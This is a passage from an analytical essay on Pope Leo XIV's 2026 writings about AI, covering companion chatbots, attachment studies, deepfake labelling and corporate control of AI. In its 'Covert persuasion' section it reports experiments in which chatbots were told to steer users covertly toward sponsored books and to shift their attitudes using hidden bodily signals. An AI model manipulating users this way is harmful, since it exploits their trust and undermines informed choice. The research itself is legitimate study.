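| Regulation can protect people from emotional attachment to chatbots | *Antiqua et nova*, paragraph 62, on "careful oversight" of deception | Sharpened |
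| The deception is worst for the most vulnerable | None; paragraph 60 of *Antiqua et nova* concerns children's habits | New |
| Affectionate and always available chatbots can secretly shape people's emotions | None | New |

In the message, Leo does not repeat the departments' concern that children who grow up with chatbots might come to treat people as they treat machines, for instance by seeing a teacher as a mere dispenser of information. He warns only about the opposite mistake, treating machines as people. He also omits the departments' approval of AI that helps people connect with one another.

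### Whether a chatbot can be a friend

Leo's two paragraphs on chatbots contain an argument with four premises:

1. Friendship requires another person who is different from us.
2. A chatbot is not such a person.
3. Its imitation of a person misleads people, above all the vulnerable.
4. People who accept the imitation in place of friends lose real encounters.

Friends can resemble each other and still differ in the way Leo's premise requires, which is that each has a life the other does not control. Two chess players who agree about everything can still surprise each other, let each other down and want to do different things on a Saturday night. This answers a possible objection, that people mostly choose friends who resemble them and so a chatbot that shared all of a user's interests would make an excellent friend. Aristotle's description of a friend as "another self" might seem to support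 the objection, but it also allows for this difference, since another self is still a separate person.

Leo's description of AI as a mirror is harder to defend. A language model learns from the writing of many people, most of whom would disagree with any particular user about something. A man whose neighbours all vote the same way could hear more unfamiliar opinions from a chatbot than from them. Developers could also train a chatbot to argue with him. So the description fits a flattering chatbot, but not everything the technology can do.

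An argumentative chatbot would still not meet the departments' description of a relationship. It has no troubles of its own to share with the user, and he can tell it to stop objecting if its objections annoy him. Fortune (2026) quotes the psychologist Nicholas Epley, who thinks that conversations with chatbots do not give people the sense of being known by another person because "in the end, there's nothing there". Research on loneliness cannot settle whether anything is there, since that depends partly on whether machines can understand. But the relationship is unlike a friendship regardless, because companies design companion chatbots to look after users who owe them nothing in return.

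### Users who know it is a machine

Many chatbot users never forget that they are talking to software. A reader can cry over a character's death in a novel without believing that the character existed, and nobody would say that the novelist had deceived her. A lonely man's conversation with a chatbot may be no different.

One answer is that people can become attached to something even when they know what it is. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested how a chatbot's warmth affects attachment. They altered the internal workings of a language model to produce five versions. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten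 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

After a month, people who had talked to the warmer versions wanted AI companionship in future more than those who had talked to the colder ones, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. They also reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, even though participants on average still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend. The warmer versions moved people's views about 14 points towards "friend".

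Despite this attachment, people found the warmer versions only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth conversation, down from 11 points in the first. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, which they regard as an early sign of dependence. They estimated that for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern.

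This is good evidence for Leo's claim that chatbots can influence emotions, and for the Italian wording in particular, because the researchers made the chatbots affectionate and people became attached to them. But Leo may be wrong to single out excessive affection. Moderate warmth produced the strongest attachment, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they were becoming warmer each year. By 2025 a typical model was fairly close to the level of warmth that produced the strongest attachment. A regulator who looked only for excessively affectionate chatbots would miss the ones people are most likely to become attached to.

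The experiment gives less support to Leo's warning about "painful consequences" for individuals. The warmer versions neither improved nor harmed participants' emotional and social health over the month. They improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over time. An average for the general population could hide serious harm to a few people, and the researchers mention lawsuits over the deaths of young users.

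Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked people to talk to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, for at least ten minutes a day. Those who most wanted someone to talk to tended to attribute more human qualities to it, and people who did so reported that the conversations had a larger effect on their relationships with family and friends. But the study measured the size of the effect whether it was good or bad, so it shows which people were more open to influence but not whether the influence harmed them.

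*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a diary and interview study of 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, describes a more extreme confusion. Four participants suggested that the companion might one day leave the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife. The sample is too small and self-selected to show how common this belief is, but it does show that a person can start out knowing what a chatbot is and later stop understanding this.

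### Loneliness and lost encounters

Leo does not discuss people who would otherwise have nobody to talk to. Suppose a widower talks to a chatbot at three in the morning because he does not want to wake his daughter. He loses no encounter with anyone. The chatbot has done him some good if he feels calmer and still goes to his usual card game, but Leo's objection applies if he gradually stops going because the chatbot is easier company.

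The departments had made the same distinction between AI that connects people and AI that replaces them. Leo also objects only to replacement, but he treats a chatbot's constant availability as a danger, while for the widower it is the main benefit. A defender of Leo could say that a friend's limited availability is part of what makes friendship valuable. If the daughter did answer the phone at three, her father would know she was giving up sleep for him, whereas a chatbot gives up nothing. That is a reason for him to value her help more, but hardly a reason to go without the chatbot when she doesn't answer.

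*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that AI companions can have benefits and cites a six-week study in which one reduced loneliness compared with no intervention. The participants also felt more connected to their university, so talking to the AI apparently did not turn them away from the people around them. But comparing the chatbot with no intervention somewhat favors it, because many other activities might have helped as much.

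*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) describes a stricter comparison. University of British Columbia researchers randomly assigned 296 new students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting another student they did not know, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot helped no more than the journal.

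At least for new students, this supports Leo's belief that another person offers something a simulation lacks. It does not show that the chatbot harmed anyone. It also does not help a university that has nobody to pair with a lonely student, or a man too ashamed to talk to a stranger.

Studies of whether chatbots replace human relationships have produced mixed results. In a study of 183 people, Guingrich and Graziano compared Replika users with people who played word games and found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships after 21 days. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week randomized study in which people who spent more time with a chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more. But the study had no group without a chatbot, and the heavier users may have talked to it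 more because their social lives were already getting worse.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed users for longer. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service with a wide range of artificial characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more socially engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Time spent with other people accounted for most of the link between chatbot engagement and well-being.

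This pattern fits Leo's warning, but the associations were small. The researchers measured chatbot use and time with other people at the same time, in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether chatbots drew users away from their friends or whether people who had lost friends turned to chatbots. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and they may have differed from those who did.

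The evidence therefore supports Leo's claim that a chatbot is a poor substitute for a person better than it supports what he implies, that people who use one will see less of others. But the experiments lasted only a few weeks, and a habit of avoiding people might take years to form. Such a habit would also be hard to test for fairly, because researchers could not ethically assign teenagers to use a chatbot as a friend for ten years.

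### Covert persuasion

Leo fears that the trust people place in affectionate chatbots will give somebody else a way to influence them, and he calls chatbots "surprisingly effective at covert persuasion". He cites no evidence, but a large experiment published three months later supports his claim.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) invited 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored", so the sponsored books were on average no better than the others. Some participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top. Others talked to a chatbot based on one of five leading language models. The table gives the results.

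| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

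The chatbot that hid its purpose was less persuasive than the one that promoted books openly, presumably because it had to promote them less forcefully. It still sold sponsored books at nearly twice the rate of the search page, and participants rarely identified what it was promoting. Leo's factual claim is therefore correct for a small purchase. A person who takes a chatbot's advice about a novel has little to lose, and changing someone's religion or vote is likely to be harder.

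When the chatbot merely listed sponsored books first, people chose them about as often as on the search page. The chatbot's greater influence came from the instruction to persuade. In ordinary commerce, a company would give that instruction and bear responsibility for it. This fits Leo's emphasis on the people who design and run these systems. The results are less encouraging for his hopes of transparency, because the warning and labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence.

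Leo attributes the persuasion to "continuous optimization of personalized interaction", which the book experiment did not test. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports a closer test, a virtual-reality experiment in which a chatbot secretly adapted to signals from participants' bodies. People's attitudes moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations when it had access to the signals, and in 12 of 46 when it did not. The experiment was small, and few people wear such sensors when they talk to a chatbot. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations made little difference to attachment. Leo's explanation of why chatbots persuade is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that they do persuade.

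None of these experiments combined persuasion with friendship, so they don't show whether the widower would be more likely to buy what his chatbot recommended after a year of nightly conversations than after a single conversation. Leo's phrase "hidden architects of our emotional states" joins two effects that researchers have mostly demonstrated separately.

### Paragraph 100 of the encyclical

Leo returned to the subject four months later in paragraph 100 of *Magnifica humanitas*, writing that artificial versions of caring words, from friendly advice to declarations of love, "can be engaging and at times genuinely helpful". He added that they can mislead "less discerning users" into thinking they have a relationship with a real person, and that simulated words build only the appearance of one. He also feared that people could lose the desire for human bonds.

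Some makers of Catholic chatbots took the first part as encouragement. Brasch, in *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?*, compared one of their products, Magisterium AI, to a ChatGPT for Catholicism. Its maker, Longbeard, had given it 27,000 Church documents as sources. In a promotional article in The Catholic Herald (2026), published some weeks before the encyclical, the makers of another product, Truthly, called it a tool that leads people towards the good things God wants for them "beyond a screen".

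An essayist for the Catholic magazine New Polity had argued that chatbots are evil insofar as they tempt people to mistake a thing for a person. In the magazine's *On the Papal Endorsement of Chatbots*, he reports that people from Truthly, Longbeard, the prayer app Hallow and other companies repeatedly sent him the sentence about helpfulness as a refutation. He says a man at Truthly called the encyclical the company's "marching orders".

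The essayist answers that Leo was stating a fact, not giving permission. He argues that a thing can be engaging and helpful and still be bad, like a motorway that gets people to work but cuts a city off from its river. His logic is sound. The makers still need to show that the help is worth the risk, and Leo does not argue that in the sentence.

He then compares translations. The English version puts the benefit in one sentence and the danger in the next, which makes the benefit easy to quote alone. The French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and German versions join them with a "but". The English word "genuinely" has no equivalent in the Romance-language versions. The Italian has *e persino utile* and the French *et même utile*, both meaning "and even useful". "Genuinely helpful" could suggest that the help is wholesome and complete, whereas "even useful" is fainter praise.

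The comparison weakens the makers' case, but not as much as New Polity suggests. A "however" that starts a new sentence signals a contrast as clearly as a "but" in the middle of one. The essayist also says that the words "at times", which he finds only in the English version, are one of the things that make that version more tempting, since a company could claim that its product is one of those cases. But the words also limit Leo's concession, because without them he grants that imitated friendship can be useful and does not say how often.

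The essayist also admits that he had not made clear whether people can resist the temptation to treat a chatbot as a person. He now accepts that many people do resist it, and that they read its answers as the output of a machine and are not harmed by them. Both sides therefore agree that a Catholic may use a chatbot without being deceived, but they disagree about whether Catholics should build more of them.

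That depends largely on what a product imitates. A program that finds and cites a passage in a council document is closer to a library catalogue than to a friend, and paragraph 100 hardly applies to it. The founder of Magisterium AI has since announced Ephrem AI, which will answer moral and spiritual questions and offer prayers. ThePrint reports that he compared it to "putting a saint in your pocket". Catholics believe that saints are living persons who hear their prayers, so a user who took the slogan seriously would be making the mistake that Leo describes. The product is due in 2027, and its design may be more modest than the slogan suggests.

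### Whether the encyclical softens the January warning

The change between January and May looks larger in the English texts than in the Italian. The January translation makes Leo sound harsher than the original by calling all chatbots excessively affectionate, and the May translation makes him sound kinder by calling their imitations genuinely helpful.

Some of the change is real, however. In January, Leo wrote in Italian that humanlike chatbots can be *persino divertente*, "even entertaining". In May he used the same adverb but replaced entertainment with usefulness, which is a bigger concession because it is harder to justify refusing something useful. Leo also changed his description of the people at risk. He had called the imitation deceptive, particularly for the most vulnerable, which implied that it deceives other people too. In the encyclical he wrote that it can mislead the less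 discerning, so a discerning user may not be deceived.

Leo still held that a simulated relationship is only the appearance of one, as the Vatican departments had taught. His concession brings him closer to the older texts, because Francis had granted in 2024 that simulation can be useful in certain fields. His January message now looks like the exception, a short warning that left out most of the benefits.

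Leo's warning about the long-term danger became more severe. In January he feared that people would lose the opportunity to meet others, and in May he feared that they would lose the desire. Losing the desire is worse because it is harder to repair. If the widower's card game closes, he will miss his friends and may look for another game, but an invitation will not help him if he no longer wants company.

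The evidence for this fear is thin. The young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* said their AI partners had given them confidence and taught them to communicate, which supports Leo's concession. They also found it harder to accept the limitations and demands of human partners after being with such accommodating companions. This falls short of losing the desire for human bonds, and 16 people's self-reports cannot establish a cause. But it suggests that the same person can get help from a chatbot and come away less patient with people.

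## Truth, deepfakes and journalism

In the 2026 message, Leo XIV discusses affectionate chatbots and fabricated news under one heading, treating both as AI imitations of things that people need to be real. Such chatbots were a new subject for a communications message, but popes had been writing about truth in the media for more than fifty years.

### From computer culture to fake news

In *The Christian Message in a Computer Culture*, John Paul II (1990) took an almost entirely hopeful view. He mainly argued that the media had become part of a culture that nobody yet fully understood, rather than mere instruments. He wanted the Church to use computers to explain its beliefs and to hear public opinion. He was grateful for "vast man-made artificial memories" that gave people instant access to human knowledge. In the same sentence he alluded to a Gospel verse about treasures new and old, from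 which the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* later took its title.

John Paul II did not ask whether these memories might contain falsehoods. Leo's warning against naive reliance on AI as "an archive of every memory" is compatible with John Paul II's view because the two popes had different machines in mind. A database in 1990 returned documents that somebody had written, whereas a language model composes a new text each time and may attribute to a Church council a sentence that no council wrote.

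Beliefnet's *Internet a new forum for proclaiming the gospel* (2002) quotes John Paul II asking whether the face and voice of Christ would emerge from the billions of images on people's screens. Leo's pairing of face and voice therefore has a precedent in an earlier communications message, though both popes could have taken it from the Bible.

In *New Technologies, New Relationships* (2009), Benedict XVI argued that people want to connect because God made them for communion, so what they share matters as well as how easily they share it. He wanted online dialogue to rest on "a genuine and mutual searching for truth". He also feared that an obsession with virtual contact could isolate people from their families and neighbours. Leo later raised a similar worry about chatbots.

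Paragraph 89 of *Antiqua et nova* repeats, word for word, a rule of Benedict's against sharing words and images that degrade human beings, promote hatred, debase sexuality or exploit the weak. Benedict was writing about social networks, and the departments applied the rule to AI-generated content. They added that people who produce or share such content should check that it is true.

Francis (2018), in *The truth will set you free*, came closest to Leo's subject. He wrote that fake news works mainly because it mimics real news, and that it holds people's attention by appealing to prejudice and to quick emotions such as anger and contempt. It spreads easily among people who never hear a different opinion. He attributed the first fake news to the serpent in Genesis, which approached Eve by pretending to be her friend. Leo also connects false friendship with false information, though he doesn't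 mention the serpent.

Francis concluded that the best antidotes to falsehood "are not strategies, but people", though he also praised laws and educational programmes against disinformation. He called journalists the protectors of news and asked them to care less about speed and audience figures and more about the causes of conflicts. In a note to his 2024 message, he referred readers to this earlier text and presented deepfakes as a new form of the same problem.

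### Misinformation, deepfakes and hallucinations

In 2018, Francis defined fake news as false information "meant to deceive and manipulate the reader". This definition requires intent, so it doesn't cover a court case that a chatbot invents by accident. In paragraph 86, *Antiqua et nova* uses a wider term, "misinformation", for falsehoods that may also be unintentional. It defines hallucination as a generative system's production of results "that appear real but are not". Paragraph 87 calls deliberate deception the more troubling problem.

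The Vatican departments defined a deepfake as a false depiction of a person that an AI algorithm has edited or generated. Francis's 2024 description was broader, covering any image that is "perfectly plausible but false". A fabricated video of an empty bridge collapsing would fit his description but not the departments' definition, although it could cause as much panic as a fake video of a person.

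Leo uses "deepfakes" only once, in a list of harms that people should learn to protect themselves from. Elsewhere he writes of fabricated "parallel 'realities'" and of AI's "outright delusions". He also says that failure to verify sources can fuel "disinformation", so a careless editor can contribute to it without lying. Many researchers reserve the word for deliberate falsehood.

### Trust and reporting on the ground

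In 2024 Francis warned that AI could cause "cognitive pollution", in which people believe false stories and broadcast them as true. The best-known fake picture of him, from March 2023, showed him in a white puffer jacket. It did him little harm, but it was a form of pollution because it gave people who had believed it a reason to trust later photographs less.

*Antiqua et nova* develops this point in paragraph 88, arguing that deepfakes "cause people to question everything" and that groups who stop caring about truth construct their own versions of the facts. Deepfakes can do damage by making people believe fake videos or doubt real ones. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his people to surrender, and viewers who believed it might have done so. A minister who really was filmed taking a bribe can now claim that the video is fake.

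Leo repeats the warning about mistrust but adds a cause, the decline of field reporting, that the departments had not mentioned in their paragraphs on misinformation. Francis had come close to this in 2024, when he welcomed AI in the media provided that it supported journalism on the ground and did not eliminate it. He also paid tribute to reporters injured or killed while showing others what they had seen. Leo goes further and claims that such reporting is already in decline, though he gives no figures.

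His emphasis makes sense as a response to deepfakes. If a video appears to show a dam bursting above a small town, experts can examine it for signs of AI, but they may disagree, and the signs become fainter as the software improves. A reporter who lives in the town can walk to the dam and look. If the local paper has closed, people elsewhere have to judge the video by how convincing it looks, and deepfakes are made to look convincing.

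In January Leo called information "a public good". In the encyclical he treated truth as a common good, which in Catholic social doctrine means something that people need for a good life and can only secure together. Trust in video evidence is a fair example, because no citizen can preserve it alone, and when a few people produce fakes, everyone loses some of it, including those who never watch them.

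### Feeds that reward anger

Most of Leo's complaint that engagement algorithms reward quick emotion and polarize society had already appeared in *Towards Full Presence*, the Dicastery for Communication's 2023 reflection on social media. It says that algorithms bring similar people together to keep them online, and may stop them from meeting anyone different. It adds that automated systems sometimes encourage extreme behaviour, and that users give minutes of their attention in exchange for free services. In 2018 Francis had mostly blamed people who manipulate social networks. The dicastery put more of the blame on how the networks are built, and Leo did the same.

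Leo says there has long been abundant evidence for his view, but he cites none. His view combines a claim about what algorithms promote with a claim that they polarize society. Evidence for the first claim does not settle the second, because a feed could reward anger without making its users' politics more extreme.

He then applies the criticism to news organizations, which he says must not let algorithms designed to win "a few extra seconds of attention" override their professional values. Francis had made a similar complaint about the "mad rush for a scoop". A scoop at least requires some news, but an angry headline on an old story may get more engagement.

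### Francis's eleven questions

Near the end of the 2024 message, Francis asked eleven questions about AI and communication. Leo wrote for the same occasion on the same subject, so the questions are a useful test of how far he advanced the discussion, though he did not set out to answer them.

| Francis's question in 2024 | Nearest answer in Leo's 2026 message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How can we protect the professionalism and dignity of media workers, and the dignity of users? | Protect authorship and ownership, and put professional values before engagement | Partly answered |
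| How can we make platforms interoperable? | None | Open |
| How can platforms accept the same responsibility as editors for content and advertising? | Platform leaders should consider the common good as well as profit | Partly answered |
| How can we make the criteria for ranking and removing search results more transparent? | Developers should be open about design principles and moderation, and users should learn why content appears in their feeds | Partly answered |
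| How can we guarantee that information processing is transparent? | Developers should practise transparency so that users can give informed consent | Partly answered |
| How can we identify authors and trace anonymous sources? | Media companies should be transparent about sources | Partly answered |
| How can we show whether an image portrays an event or simulates it? | Clearly mark content that AI has generated or manipulated | Answered |
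| How can we avoid depending on a single source? | Do not treat AI as the source of all knowledge, and check its sources elsewhere | Partly answered |
| How can we preserve pluralism and show the complexity of reality? | Teach critical thinking and include the people involved in a story | Partly answered |
| How can we make such a costly, energy-hungry technology sustainable? | None | Open |
| How can we make it accessible to developing countries? | None, though he wants AI literacy to reach people on the margins | Open |

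Francis asked how to do each of these things, and Leo mostly says who should do them. This is some progress, because people can easily ignore a duty that isn't assigned to anyone. But a developer who already agrees that ranking should be transparent would not learn from Leo what to publish.

Interoperability lets people on one platform exchange messages with people on another, or take their contacts with them when they leave. Without it, a woman who dislikes what an algorithm shows her may stay only because her friends are there. Leo does not mention interoperability, though it is relevant to his worry about the power of a handful of companies.

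The omission of poorer countries is more surprising, because Benedict XVI wrote in 2009 that it would be "a tragedy for the future of humanity" if poor and marginalized people had no access to new means of communication. Leo asks for education for people who feel excluded by technological change, but AI literacy courses are of limited use to people without an internet connection.

### Hard cases for the marking rule

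Leo's clearest answer is to require media companies to clearly mark content that AI has generated or manipulated, so that it is "distinguished from content created by humans". The departments had already written, in a paragraph on education in *Antiqua et nova* (84), that the use of AI should always be transparent. Leo turned this general principle into a practical demand. But his wording assumes that people can sort content into two kinds, and much published work is a mixture of AI and human work.

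If a newspaper uses AI to translate an interview with a Ukrainian farmer, software has generated every English word, so the rule seems to require a label. But "AI-generated interview" would wrongly suggest that the farmer never spoke. "Translated with AI and checked by a Ukrainian speaker" would tell readers what they need to know. Francis praised AI in 2024 for helping people who don't share a language, so it would be odd to treat the translation as suspect in itself. A video in which software makes the farmer appear to speak English needs a more prominent label, because viewers will otherwise believe they are hearing him.

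A photographer might use AI to brighten a dark picture of a protest or to remove a police officer from it. Both pictures are literally "manipulated by AI", but only removing the officer changes what viewers learn about the protest. Francis's question about whether an image portrays an event or simulates it distinguishes the two cases better than Leo's rule does. His question also applies if the photographer removes the officer by hand with older software, which Leo's rule would not cover.

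The hardest case is an article that AI drafts and an editor checks. Suppose a newspaper gives a chatbot the minutes of a council meeting, and the editor confirms every figure and quotation before publishing the report. One could argue that the article needs no label, since the editor answers for it just as she would if a trainee had written it. The European Union's AI Act is roughly in line with this argument, since it exempts text from its disclosure duty when someone has reviewed it and accepts editorial responsibility.

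Leo's wording gives no such exemption, and he has reason not to give one, since he objects to products without an author and wants news from people who were present. A reader of the council report might want to know that nobody from the paper attended the meeting, so nobody at the paper would have noticed an argument missing from the minutes. Editors also differ in how carefully they check, and a hurried one may correct only the spelling.

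A more flexible rule would require a label whenever AI's contribution would change how a reasonable reader judged the content. This fits Leo's principle that the media earn trust through accuracy and transparency, and it gives sensible results for the farmer and the brightened photograph. But it lets a company that wants to avoid a label decide what a reasonable reader would think. Leo's literal rule is cruder, but violations of it are much easier to spot.

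### Whether labels change what people believe

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI images that had circulated online. Every label they tested lowered belief in the posts, on average by between a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. A label saying that AI had generated the image lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, and one saying that the image was altered, manipulated or fabricated lowered it by 0.27. An editor who labeled the brightened photograph "manipulated" would therefore make readers doubt a protest that took place.

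A warning can also reduce a deepfake's influence without eliminating it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), published about three weeks before Leo's message, reports three experiments. In one, people watched a deepfake of a fictional official admitting that he had taken a bribe, then rated his guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to 3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning that it was impossible to say. The average rating was 2.14 among those who received no warning and 0.62 among those who had been told that this particular video was a deepfake. A comparison group, who saw a version in which background noise covered the confession, gave an average rating of −0.29.

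The warning removed most of the video's influence, but people still leaned towards a guilty verdict because of evidence they had reason to think worthless, even when they believed the warning. However, the official was fictional, and some participants may have assumed that a story about a bribe needed a guilty man. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule out this sort of explanation.

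The same experiment supports the departments' fear that deepfakes will make people question everything. Some participants watched a genuine recording of the confession after a general reminder that deepfakes exist. They rated the official's guilt at 1.49, compared with 2.18 among those who had no reminder. Media education that only teaches people to be suspicious could also make them doubt genuine recordings.

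Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found the same partial effect in two experiments with 1,250 people each. A deepfake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run crash, and viewers who had seen a warning still thought him guiltier than people who never saw the video. The researchers suggest that a warning leaves a gap in the story, because viewers still don't know who drove the car and the politician is the only suspect they have been given. If they are right, a news organization would do better to report what really happened than to only label the fake, which is another argument for Leo's emphasis on reporters.

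Labels also have a drawback for honest publishers. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC page. Half of them also saw a note saying that ChatGPT had generated it. Those who saw the note rated the article as slightly less accurate, by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, and were less interested in the policy, but the note did not change their support for it. According to Wittenberg and colleagues, earlier research found that people distrust even true headlines with an AI label, because they assume that AI made up the whole story. The editor of the council report could reduce this problem by saying on the label what she had checked.

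A more serious problem is that people who set out to deceive will not label their work. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research on the "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some items make items without warnings more credible. If responsible newspapers follow Leo's rule and propagandists do not, some readers may take the missing label as a sign that the propaganda is authentic. The Debrief, a science news site, reports on a study in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. The researchers had not expected this result, and it may not hold generally, since Wittenberg and colleagues found the opposite for misleading images.

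Labels seem to have the least effect on arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), more than 1,500 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points, according to *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026). Labels naming an AI or a human expert as the author made no difference, although most people believed the labels.

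An argument for paying student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it, and readers can examine the reasons for themselves. A video of a confession, however, is evidence only if the confession took place. Leo's rule is therefore most useful for images and recordings presented as showing real events. For opinion pieces, it will probably change few minds, but readers may still want to know whether the writer is a person who holds the opinion.

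## Corporate power, regulation and education

Leo looks to company leaders, developers, lawmakers and teachers to address how chatbots behave and who controls them, which labels on AI-generated content do not change. Like Francis before him, he gives them duties because he does not think technology is neutral.

### Why technology is not neutral

If AI were neutral, as people often say tools are, only its users would need rules. A knife, for example, can cut bread or hurt someone, and whoever is holding it is to blame for the harm.

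Pope Francis (2023) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, his message for the 2024 World Day of Peace, that the values of the people involved shape the direction of research and innovation, so the results always have an ethical dimension. In the 2024 communications message, he said that algorithms are not neutral and that people therefore need "to act preventively".

The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* says that people can direct AI, like other tools, towards good or bad ends (paragraph 40). It also says that technological products reflect the worldview of their developers, owners, users and regulators, and can influence people's values in turn (paragraph 41).

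Suppose two companies build companion apps on the same language model. One app says goodnight when a user mentions she is tired. The other asks her one more question, because its owners earn more from longer conversations. She may get less sleep with the second app even if she wants the same thing from both.

Leo XIV writes in the 2026 message that AI models can impose their builders' ways of thinking. This repeats the idea that technology is not neutral, though he does not use the word "neutral". He also wants people to treat AI systems as tools, which is compatible with this view because a tool can favour some uses over others. For example, a designer can put an armrest in the middle of a park bench so that people can sit on it but not sleep on it.

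Technology is not neutral because its designers make choices, but that does not establish which choices are wrong. The app that says goodnight also reflects somebody's view of what is good for the user. Every design does this, so it matters who decides and by what standard.

### The technocratic paradigm

Pope Francis thought efficiency too often becomes the standard. In the peace message, he described a "technocratic system" that allies the economy with technology and tends to ignore anything outside its immediate interests. Paragraph 54 of *Antiqua et nova* adds that this outlook includes the belief that technology alone can solve all the world's problems.

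A town council that wanted to reduce loneliness among pensioners might compare a lunch club with a chatbot by the cost of an hour's conversation. The chatbot would be much cheaper, but that measure leaves out most of what the club provides, such as a reason to get dressed and somebody who notices when a member is missing. The technocratic mistake is to decide by that measure alone, and the council could make it without any bad intentions.

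The 2026 message does not use the phrase "technocratic paradigm", but Leo makes a similar objection when he says the challenge is "not technological, but anthropological", since a problem about what human beings are will not have a purely technical solution. Francis was more careful in the peace message, where he called the challenges "technical, but also anthropological, educational, social and political". Leo's version is more memorable but less accurate, because engineers have technical work to do, such as making chatbots invent fewer facts.

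### From a "select few" to a "handful of companies"

In 2024, Francis described two possible futures. Power could be concentrated so that "a select few can condition the thought of others", or everyone could take part in developing thought. He did not identify the "select few".

A year later, the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* described this concentration of power as already happening and identified the few who held it as "powerful companies". Paragraph 53 connects their power with a lack of accountability, because no single person can oversee the enormous datasets behind an AI system. This makes it easier for a company to use the system to steer public opinion in its own interest. Paragraph 64 warns that large technology companies could keep the value AI creates while the businesses that use it gain little.

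Leo XIV writes that "only a handful of companies" stand behind AI, and he calls their control "oligopolistic", a term for markets with only a few sellers. He adds, without naming anyone, that the media recently presented the companies' founders as the creators of the "Person of the Year 2025", a reference to *Time* magazine's choice of the architects of AI.

Leo's fear that these companies could subtly influence people's behaviour repeats paragraph 53. He also fears that they could rewrite history. Francis had raised a similar concern in one of his eleven questions, where he mentioned search engines "capable of celebrating or canceling persons and opinions, histories and cultures". Leo applies it specifically to AI and the history of the Church. A search engine can rank a document so low that few people find it, but a chatbot may answer a student's question about the Council of Trent without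 showing any documents. Leo does not repeat the economic worry from paragraph 64.

"A handful" fairly describes the companies that can afford to train the most powerful models. It describes the use of AI less accurately, because some developers publish models that others can download and adapt. A diocese could run such a model on its own computers and connect it to its own archives. The original developer would still have shaped the model, but could not quietly change its answers about the diocese's history later.

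In *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo returned to private power over AI and extended the argument to alignment, the work of making AI systems act on the values and intentions people want them to have. He objected that a few people decide what those values are, an objection that follows from the view that technology is not neutral. Even if a company fully aligned a chatbot with its own values, people who don't share them would have no more say than before.

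The encyclical also calls for "disarming" AI. Cusimano Love (2026), in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, an Arms Control Association article, reads this as a task for citizens, AI builders, governments and international organizations, who should not leave the main decisions to "the tech elites alone". The word therefore covers more than weapons. It may also mislead, because disarming can mean destroying weapons, while Leo wants people to keep AI and share control of it.

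In January Leo was bolder in describing the problem of oligopoly than in proposing solutions. He asks platform leaders to consider the common good, but the oligopoly would remain even if they did. He does not mention competition law or public alternatives to commercial AI.

### Subsidiarity

The Catholic principle of subsidiarity holds that the smallest or most local body able to make a decision well should make it. This older principle could have helped Leo connect the problem of power with a remedy. *Antiqua et Nova* states in paragraph 42 that responsibility for managing AI wisely belongs to every level of society, "guided by the principle of subsidiarity".

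Subsidiarity supports local decisions and, where local bodies are too weak, national or international ones. A village school, for example, can decide whether its pupils may use a chatbot for essays, because the teachers know the pupils. The school cannot inspect how a company trained the chatbot, but a national regulator might be able to. If the company moves to a country with weaker rules, the regulator will need help from other governments.

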